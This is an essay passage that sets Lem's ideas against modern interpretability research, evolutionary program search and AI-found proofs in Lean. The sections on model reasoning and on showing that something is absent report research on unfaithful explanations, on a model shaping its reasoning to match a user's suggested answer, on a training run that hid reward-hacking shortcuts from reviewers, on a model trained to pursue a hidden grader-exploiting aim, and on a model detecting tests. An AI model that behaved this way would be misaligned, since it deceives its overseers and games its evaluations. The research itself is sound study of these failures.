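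Checking one network against others would not have helped either. Aircraft makers run two, three or even four versions of important control software, written by separate teams, so that two can outvote one that fails. Lem had suggested something similar, "antagonistic" machines that would check one another, and wondered what people should do if the machines disagreed. The asthma case has the opposite problem, because three networks trained on the same records would have agreed and been wrong.

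More recent evidence suggests that London's approach works when someone carries out the test. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening either in the usual way, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or with a neural network that sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the network detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. Nobody had to explain the network to obtain this result. However, radiologists still made the decisions, and the result applies to women and X-ray machines like those in Sweden.

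Hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis warning program without such a test when Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it independently at one of them. They found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The program was an ordinary statistical formula that experts could have read, but its maker kept the details secret, so in Burrell's terms the problem was secrecy. Neither London nor Rudin would have approved of using the program.

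### Lem and the perceptron

Brown calls Lem's foresight about neural networks "astounding". His main evidence is a passage in the fourth chapter of *Summa Technologiae* about perceptrons, early neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Lem describes them as artificial retinas connected at random to "pseudo-neuron" elements, and says they learn to recognize digits or letters using a relatively simple algorithm. They could not yet recognize faces, but Lem thought larger ones were very promising and might "take us closer to understanding 'intuition'".

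Lem liked perceptrons because they worked "more or less", without strict logic and without a general theory of how they did it. He argued that such devices must have been easier for evolution to produce than logical ones, since animals managed without logic for so long. This was a good judgement at a time when many researchers hoped to program intelligence as a set of logical rules. He was also perceptive about chess, saying that human champions still beat machines because they saw the board as a whole. Deep Blue won without this ability, but the programs that have since surpassed it combine a search through possible moves with a trained network that evaluates the whole position.

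Perceptrons were not obscure, however. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected future ones to recognize people, call out their names and translate speech instantly, which is bolder than anything in Lem's passage. Lem mainly expected them to read texts into computers and save the operators' time. He denied that they were more accurate models of the brain than ordinary digital machines. A page or two later he turns to a machine that would create scientific theories and says that "we are still unable to sketch it out even briefly", so he evidently did not think that he had just described the beginnings of one. (Brown dates the passage to 1964, but it may be later.)

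Brown also quotes a passage in which Lem imagines a gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers, which can reply to any question without understanding it. The gramophone reminds Brown of chatbots, but in Lem's account it becomes intelligent without training, because its designer keeps redesigning it and finally builds in deduction and induction.

Lem also discusses whether such machines follow an algorithm at all. He says this depends on whether an algorithm must stay fixed or may restructure itself through feedback as it runs. Once a system's behaviour is "plastic", he argues, the concept of an algorithm used in logic no longer applies. This describes a trained network quite well, because its weights are not instructions that anyone wrote.

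The work of Alexey Ivakhnenko, from whom Lem took his example of the wandering tortoise, is a better candidate for an early form of deep learning. In 1965 Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a method for building networks layer by layer. A computer fitted many small formulas to pairs of inputs, tested them on data it had held back, and discarded the ones that did badly. The outputs of the remaining formulas became the inputs for the next layer. This method is much closer than the perceptron to Lem's information farm, which has sieves and a second generation of models built on the first. It also includes the test on fresh data that Lem left out.

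## Working out how a trained network does its task

Lem thought the designer of a black box might be able to find out how it works but would have little reason to try. Hundreds of researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability now try to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Their progress depends on the goal, because explaining a single thing a network does is much easier than explaining the whole network or showing that it will never do something.

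### Addition on five dials

The field's best-known complete success concerns a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the kind of network behind chatbots to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 if the total was 113 or more. Clocks do the same with 12. For example, 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received the numbers as arbitrary labels, with nothing to indicate that 71 comes after 70.

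The network had learned to do the sums by trigonometry. Its method works like a dial with 113 marks and a hand that moves 14 marks for every unit. For 70, the hand moves 980 marks, which is eight full turns and 76 marks. For 60, it moves seven full turns and 49 marks. The remaining 76 and 49 marks add up to 125, or one full turn and 12 marks, so the hand stops at mark 12. It also stops there for 17, which is 70 + 60 − 113. The subtraction needs no separate step because a full turn returns the hand to the same mark.

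The network has no hands to turn, so it stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle. If *x* and *y* are the angles for the two numbers, it combines them by the school identities

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

Each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* then gets a score,

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* is the number of marks per unit. The score is 1 if the hand would stop in the same place for *c* as for *a* + *b*.

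One dial would be unreliable, because with *k* = 14 the hand stops at mark 11 for the number 25, next to the correct place. The network therefore uses five dials and adds up their scores.

| Marks per unit (*k*) | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
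| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

This table weights all the dials equally, though the network gives some more weight than others. With equal weights, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, which both score 2.59.

The researchers first suspected something like this because numbers throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. People can see patterns that aren't there, so the researchers also tested the idea by interfering with the network. For 433 of the 512 units in its main layer, a simple formula built from the sines and cosines of a single dial accounted for most of the unit's activity. When they replaced all 433 units with their formulas, the error rose by only 3 percent. Removing any one of the five dials from the output did serious damage. Removing everything except the five dials reduced the error by 70 percent, so the rest of the output had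 been doing slight harm.

The explanation also showed why the network improved so suddenly during training. At first it memorized its examples and did badly on all other sums. Around the ten-thousandth round of training, it suddenly began to get nearly all of them right, which researchers call grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew about the dials, they looked for them in earlier versions of the network and found that they had been forming gradually since about round 1,400. The sudden improvement came when the training procedure, which penalized large weights, removed the memorized answers. Anyone who judged the network only by its results on new sums would have seen almost no progress for thousands of rounds, and might well have stopped training it.

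*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a network that does the same sums by a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), however, found the same trigonometry in a network that generates a picture of the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

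A commercial language model performs many tasks, and because of superposition most of its units have more than one meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method in detail. The first step is to train a second network to imitate most of the model.

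The second network has to reproduce the output of Haiku's layers of units from a far larger set of "features", 30 million in all. A penalty discourages it from using many features at once, so each one tends to specialize. For the two units that recorded apples, bridges and taxes between them, it would ideally end up with three features, one for each topic. The researchers label a feature, for example "Texas", based on the passages of text that activate it.

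They then trace how the features affect one another on a particular text. If a feature has activity *a* and its connection to a later feature has strength *w*, it contributes *aw* to the later one, and these contributions add up. Even a short text can produce millions of connections. A program discards the weaker ones, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers sort what remains into groups by hand and draw a diagram.

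The diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers have to test it on Haiku itself. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin. The diagram shows an intermediate step in which features for Texas become active. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, Haiku answered Sacramento.

For 36 + 59, the diagram shows several parallel routes. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the answer is 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but it gave 91, so the diagram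 leaves something out.

The feature for adding a final 6 to a final 9 is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. It was active when Haiku predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959. When the researchers substituted the feature for 9 + 9, Haiku's answer changed from 1995, which is correct, to 1998. It would be hard to guess from Haiku's answers that it uses the same feature to do sums and to date journal volumes.

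Asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Unlike Lem's jumper, who could not write down the mathematics of his jump, Haiku gave an explanation, but it described a method it had not used. The text it learned from contains many examples of people carrying the 1, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to add and learned to explain addition by different processes.

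These are the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what was happening in the model. The method also takes as given the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words to draw on at each point, so it can show what information moved but not why. In a smaller test model, the best imitation gave the same next word as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult texts.

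Another doubt is whether the features belong to the model or to the method. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose used a related method twice on the same layer of a language model, changing only the random starting values, and found that about 30 percent of the features matched. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a formal critique of the field, cites their result. The features may still be useful, but they may not be a reliable inventory of the model's parts.

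### What a model writes about its reasoning

Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 did no harm, but people increasingly rely on such explanations. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for mistakes and misconduct. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because on a long problem the model needs its written steps to work out the answer. Still, those steps may not be the ones that determined the answer.

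In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate such a cosine unaided. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the diagram shows that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. (The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76.) When the researchers suggested other answers, the supposed cosine changed to match. Haiku does know the square root of 64, and when the calculation used that instead, it got 8 whatever answer they suggested.

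Training can make the written reasoning even less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut means getting a good score without doing the task, as the evolved program did when it returned an empty list. The run was small and contributed to no released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

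If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26 percent is treated as a rise in their number, it took 126 by the end. A person reading the reasoning would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end. Hidden shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, but the reader would have reported a modest improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

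So developers who want to read a model's reasoning have to avoid rewarding it for reasoning that reads well. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That precaution may not be enough in future. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it did not yet exist. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it reason partly outside the usual sequence of steps. That leaves less of the reasoning for anyone to read.

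### Networks with most of the connections missing

A developer can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections.

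They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a particular job, such as closing a quotation. In the programming language Python, text can stand between single or double quotation marks, as long as both ends match. The model closes a quotation with 12 components and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quotation is due to end, the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The model could still close quotations when the researchers disabled everything else, but not when they disabled these components.

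Another task was to close a list with one bracket or, if the list was inside another list, with two. The model chooses between them by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This is a poor method because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose a nested list opens two brackets and a flat list opens one. After ten symbols the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 symbols the nested list's average has dropped to 0.05, so the model will close it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made mistakes on the same lists.

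The researchers knew how the model counted brackets well enough to name a situation in which it would fail. This is good evidence that explanations have practical value.

For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes it easier to understand but worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of remaining weights is better in both respects, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of such weights. They say these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They have also tried using a sparse model as a translation of an ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

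Work in 2026 has extended the approach without removing that limit. In the apple network, the number 1.37 meant nothing on its own, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in sparse networks a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a model for testing interpretation methods, but the model has only five layers and was trained on very simple stories. If *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is right that fairly few of an ordinary network's units take part in a given task, such networks may be less tangled than they seemed.

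### Settling for less

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the adding network, now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering. It would pick problems that matter for AI safety and measure its progress on concrete tasks. It would try the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes, and turn to complicated ones only when those failed. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of a Claude model that could detect when people were testing it. Anthropic's researchers had more success with a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity than with elaborate methods.

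Nanda had already explained the change of mind in an interview. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he did not expect to understand enough to give robust guarantees. Wiblin, introducing the interview, calls the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers have to beat methods that never look inside the model, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it improves understanding. It adds that some popular tools, which use a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, can produce descriptions that have no basis in that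 activity.

The critics have a point about discovery. Nobody would have found the five dials by trying to raise the network's score, which was already nearly perfect. But analyzing the adding network took a lot of manual work, and that network did only one task. A team that wants to catch a model cheating next month is probably right to start with whatever method catches it. The two sides mostly disagree about how to spend the next few years, since neither has a complete explanation of any large model.

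### Showing that something is absent

A partial explanation may be enough to show that a model does something, but to show that it never will, researchers have to be confident that they have not missed another way the model could do it.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model whose trainers had deliberately given it the hidden aim of exploiting supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers. For example, the program was supposed to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about themselves. The trainers had also penalized the model for mentioning this aim. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when the same remarks appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing this and similar features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to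 12 percent.

That is impressive, but the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for, and the verse did not disappear. The chocolate result was less encouraging. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate" mainly by routes that did not involve the suspicious features, so checking only those features would have missed most of the cause.

A feature can also fail to activate when it should. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described features that seemed to mark every word beginning with a certain letter but stayed off for some of those words, because a feature for the particular word activated instead. If a feature for deception behaved like this, its inactivity would be poor evidence of honesty.

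How much a clean inspection is worth depends on how often the method would find a problem that was there. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous habit, and that an inspection would reveal the habit a quarter of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percent, which is hardly reassuring. If the inspection would reveal the habit 99 times in 100, the probability would fall to about 0.1 percent. The quarter is only an illustration, but Lindsey and colleagues themselves say that a failure to find problems with their present methods should change nobody's mind very much.

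A computer can try all 12,769 sums on the adding network in a moment, so nobody needs an explanation of the network to rule out mistakes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 words, so testing can't cover them all. An explanation would be most valuable for networks like this, but nobody has fully explained one.

A complete explanation may not always be necessary. Thompson and Layzell had only a partial explanation of their chip, but it let them rule out one kind of late malfunction. Similarly, someone might find a bottleneck in a language model that every plan to deceive has to pass through, and monitor it. Nobody has yet shown that such a bottleneck exists.

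## Programs, theories and proofs found by machine selection

If people could read a machine's output, or at least check it, they wouldn't need to take the machine apart like this. Lem expected the information farm to produce such output. Researchers have since built systems that breed equations, programs and hypotheses, and in 2026 machines proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. These systems work with written symbols from the start, so people don't have to decode the results from molecules.

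### Equations bred from a pendulum

A statistician normally chooses the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and uses a computer to find the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, an evolutionary algorithm searches for the form as well. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, tried this on four devices from undergraduate physics: one mass on springs, two masses on springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, which has a second pendulum hanging from the first and can swing chaotically. They tracked the motion and calculated velocities and accelerations from it. The program started with random combinations of arithmetic operations, sines, cosines, constants and the measured variables, then recombined and mutated the better ones.

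Schmidt and Lipson were looking for quantities that stay constant while the device moves, as energy does. But infinitely many formulas are trivially constant, such as cos² *x* + sin² *x*, which Ashby's air molecules also produced and which equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. They therefore required each formula to predict how much one variable changes when another does.

Suppose a mass on a spring is 3 units from its resting point and moving outwards at 4 units a second. A hundredth of a second later it has reached 3.04 and slowed to 3.97. Its position *x* has changed by 0.04 and its velocity *v* by −0.03, a ratio of −1.33. If some quantity *f* stays constant, calculus requires that

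Δ*x*/Δ*v* ≈ −(∂*f*/∂*v*) / (∂*f*/∂*x*).

For *f* = *x*² + *v*², which is proportional to the energy, the right-hand side is −*v*/*x*, or −1.33, as observed. For *x* + *v* it is −1, which is wrong. For cos² *x* + sin² *x* both derivatives are zero, so the formula predicts nothing and fails the test.

The published formula lacks the minus sign. Without it, *x*² + *v*² fails and *v*² − *x*² passes, although *v*² − *x*² is not constant. It is proportional to the Lagrangian, the difference between kinetic and potential energy, from which physicists derive equations of motion. This may be why the program returned Lagrangians as well as energies.

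The results depended on the data the program was given. It found the equation of a circle when given only the pendulum's positions, energy laws when given velocities, and Newton's second law, for the simpler devices, when given accelerations. For fast, chaotic swings of the double pendulum, it produced a law that angular momentum is conserved, which is nearly true at speeds where gravity hardly matters. For slow swings, it produced approximations that hold only for small angles. It needed both kinds of data to find the exact law.

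Schmidt and Lipson said the program had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer examined the fitness function and disputed this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (2012), which the journal *Science* rejected. In any case, people had chosen which variables to measure and which operations to allow, as the scholars do on Lem's farm. When Schmidt and Lipson removed sines and cosines, the program used powers of the angle instead.

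The program also tested equations on data it had held back and favoured short ones, neither of which Lem's farm did. For each device it returned about ten equations of different lengths. Accuracy jumped at a certain length and hardly improved after that, and the equation at the jump was always an exact law. The search took a few minutes for one mass on springs and 30 to 40 hours for the double pendulum. Starting with pieces of the equations for simpler devices cut the double pendulum search to seven or eight hours.

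Schmidt and Lipson still had to work out what a correct equation meant. The law for the double pendulum contained several unexplained constants. They simulated double pendulums with various masses and lengths, fitted the law to each, and ran the search again on the constants. All of them were combinations of the masses and lengths, apart from the number 19.6, which is twice the acceleration due to gravity. This second search resembles the second generation on Lem's farm.

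On the radio programme *Radiolab* in 2010, Lipson described giving the program measurements of living bacteria from Gürol Süel's laboratory. It produced equations that fitted well, but nobody could say what they meant, and the scientists did not feel they could publish them. Physicists could interpret the pendulum equations because they already knew about energy.

Later researchers have used symbolic regression to translate neural networks into equations. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the motions of the Sun, planets and larger moons over thirty years, then bred equations to match the forces the network had learned. They got Newton's law of gravitation. They had not given the network the masses, but they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion.

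### Programs that a language model edits

Random mutation works well enough on short equations, but it ruins most programs. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2023, uses a language model to make the changes. AlphaEvolve, its successor of 2025, works in much the same way:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and an evaluator, another program that gives each candidate a score.
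2. The computer picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the language model.
3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The best programs go into a database, from which the computer picks again.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to breed programs instead of the things the programs make. Suppose we want a network of 50 points with as many lines as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. With 1,225 pairs of points, there are 2^1225 possible networks, about 10^369. A computer that adds and removes lines at random will usually get stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves. The best network has 175 lines and is very regular, so a short program can draw it, and a search among short programs favours regular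 networks from the start.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns a generalization of the card game Set. The game has 81 cards that differ in four features, such as colour and shape, with three possibilities for each. Three cards make a "set" if, in every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and mathematicians had found a collection of 496 without a set. FunSearch found a program that builds one of 512. For any two cards, exactly one other card completes a set, so a computer can check the collection almost instantly by testing whether it contains the completing card for any of its 130,816 pairs.

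FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve changes whole files of hundreds of lines, can spend hours testing each one, and needs only thousands of suggestions. It can breed several populations separately to keep one family of programs from taking over. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes another way it can prevent this, which is to weigh traits such as length as well as the score.

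In their first report on AlphaEvolve, Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) described a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the best method known for such tables since 1969 had taken 49. The system also fitted 593 equal spheres around another of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Within Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide, and it sped up a calculation used in training the Gemini models by 23 percent. Although Google had an excellent measure of results, it chose the scheduling rule over a trained neural network partly because engineers could read the rule and correct its mistakes.

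Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer for most of them and improved on it for several. For difficult problems, they bred programs that search for a mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. Each program had a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. People generally could not understand the winning search programs, but they could examine the objects those programs found. When the researchers instead asked for one program that worked for every size of a problem, the results were often easier to read. In one case AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second system proved that it works, and a third turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

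The quality of the language model mattered less than one might expect. On one easy problem, a model costing about a fifteenth as much as a stronger one needed twice as many attempts but still beat the published record for a few dollars. Using only the best model was sometimes worse than mixing in a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's odder suggestions added variety.

The evaluator mattered a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring methods that led to valid solutions. Both can be true, because some problems come with an obvious score, such as a number of lines or spheres. In others, people find out what they want only by seeing what the system gives them, and Lem's scholars would have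 had the same trouble with their sieves.

Several groups have built successors. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system updated in March 2026, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. EvoX (March 2026) also evolves the search procedure itself. *CVEvolve* (2026) looks for programs that process raw scientific data. A Google system that Eser Aygün and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026 is perhaps the closest to Lem's purpose. It writes scientific software and revises it to improve its score. It produced 14 programs that forecast American hospital admissions for COVID-19 better than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Like Lem's sieve, the system selected programs by checking them against a record of real events.

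### Hypotheses in a tournament

Most scientific ideas do not come with an evaluator. Google's Co-Scientist, which *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes, uses several copies of a language model to propose hypotheses, criticize them, revise them, and judge debates between them. It rates hypotheses as chess federations rate players. If *A* has a rating of *R_A* and *B* of *R_B*, the system expects *A* to win with probability

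1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76 percent of the time. A hypothesis that beats a stronger one gains more points, and the system revises and combines the leaders.

The tournament rating measures how well a hypothesis does in front of a judge that learned from much the same texts as the hypothesis's author. If a false belief is common in those texts, a hypothesis that relies on it may win every debate. The tournament is useful for deciding which hypotheses to test, but they still need to be tested.

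Google's collaborators therefore tested some of the winners in the laboratory. The system suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One was KIRA6, a compound nobody had previously proposed for this disease. In another test, the system had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. After two days, its top hypothesis was that these pieces pick up tails from different viruses. José Penadés and his group in London had established this over several years but had not yet published it. The result is impressive, but the system had access to a 2023 paper by the group that already contained a strong hint.

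### How these systems compare with the farm

| Stage | Lem's farm | Schmidt and Lipson | AlphaEvolve | Co-Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | trillions of molecules made in advance | random changes and recombination | a language model's edits | a language model's proposals |
| Carrier | a molecule | an equation | a program | a paragraph of English |
| Sieve | the present state of a real process | recorded motion | an evaluator written by people | debates, then experiments |
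| Generalization | a second generation that models the first | a second search, on the constants | one program scored on many sizes | combining the leading hypotheses |
| Translation | a code that Lem does not describe | finding out what the terms mean | reading the program or the object it makes | none needed |

Only the sieves in the second and third columns always compare candidates with a real-world process. AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the network of 50 points compares candidates with a definition, which is enough for a mathematical problem. Unlike Lem's carriers, the systems also breed.

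These systems depart most from Lem, who wanted to bypass brains, in their source of variation. A language model can suggest sensible changes to a program because it has learned from an enormous number of programs that people wrote and understood. This makes the search much faster and the results easier to read. But it also makes the systems draw on the work of scientists, whom Lem expected to run out, and nobody knows how well the systems would do in a subject on which people had written nothing.

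### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best filter for separating correct results from incorrect ones. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes every step in a form that a small program called the kernel can check against a few axioms. The check doesn't require the kernel, or anyone who runs it, to understand what the proof is about.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution shows that a flow that starts out smooth can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that they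 took 88 hours. OpenAI released the proof together with a version in Lean.

That proof concerns a fluid subject to a smooth outside force. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem, written in 2000, allows such a force, but many mathematicians cared more about the case without one. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof for that case. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the related Euler equations, which ignore friction within the fluid.

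On the same day, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out; the proof also covers a more general version. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), it came as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, someone working full time would need nearly twelve years to read it. There was no readable paper, because versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

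Within a day, mathematicians had verified the proof. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted shortly before: whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Computers can check the second and third. Rubinstein addressed the fourth by running a second, independently written kernel, which checked nearly 1.5 million items and found no errors.

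A person has to answer the first question. Anyone can easily prove that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers. A proof of a badly written statement would be like the evolved program that passed its sorting test by returning an empty list. The Riemann hypothesis was fairly safe from this, because Alpöge's theorem had to match a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. That statement is short enough to read, and somebody still has to understand it, but nobody has to understand the proof.

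### Answers and explanations

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the November results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof came first because it exists in a form people can read. The Navier–Stokes proof came second. It is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. In that proof, a computer builds an approximate solution whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a further argument shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean, came last.

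De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the gap by distinguishing two notions of proof. A logical proof is one a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI had produced an answer in September but perhaps not a solution. They add that an idea without a complete proof can be just as much of an obstacle, since others cannot safely build on it.

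The declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), which 25 Fields medalists signed three days after OpenAI's announcement, makes a similar complaint that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark. The signatories call solving a problem "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and say it used to be a reliable sign that someone had found a new idea. They also say that supervisors choose problems to develop their students' skills, and that a machine's answer doesn't help the student.

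Lem's gardener is a poor analogy for mathematics here. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes question has little direct practical importance, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can do. People worked on it mainly for the methods they expected to discover, which correspond to the gardener's tree rather than its fruit. Tao feared that a largely machine-made solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

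Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections will become less convincing with time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what machines produce in the same way. Lem would have disagreed, because he denied that a choir of scientists can understand anything.

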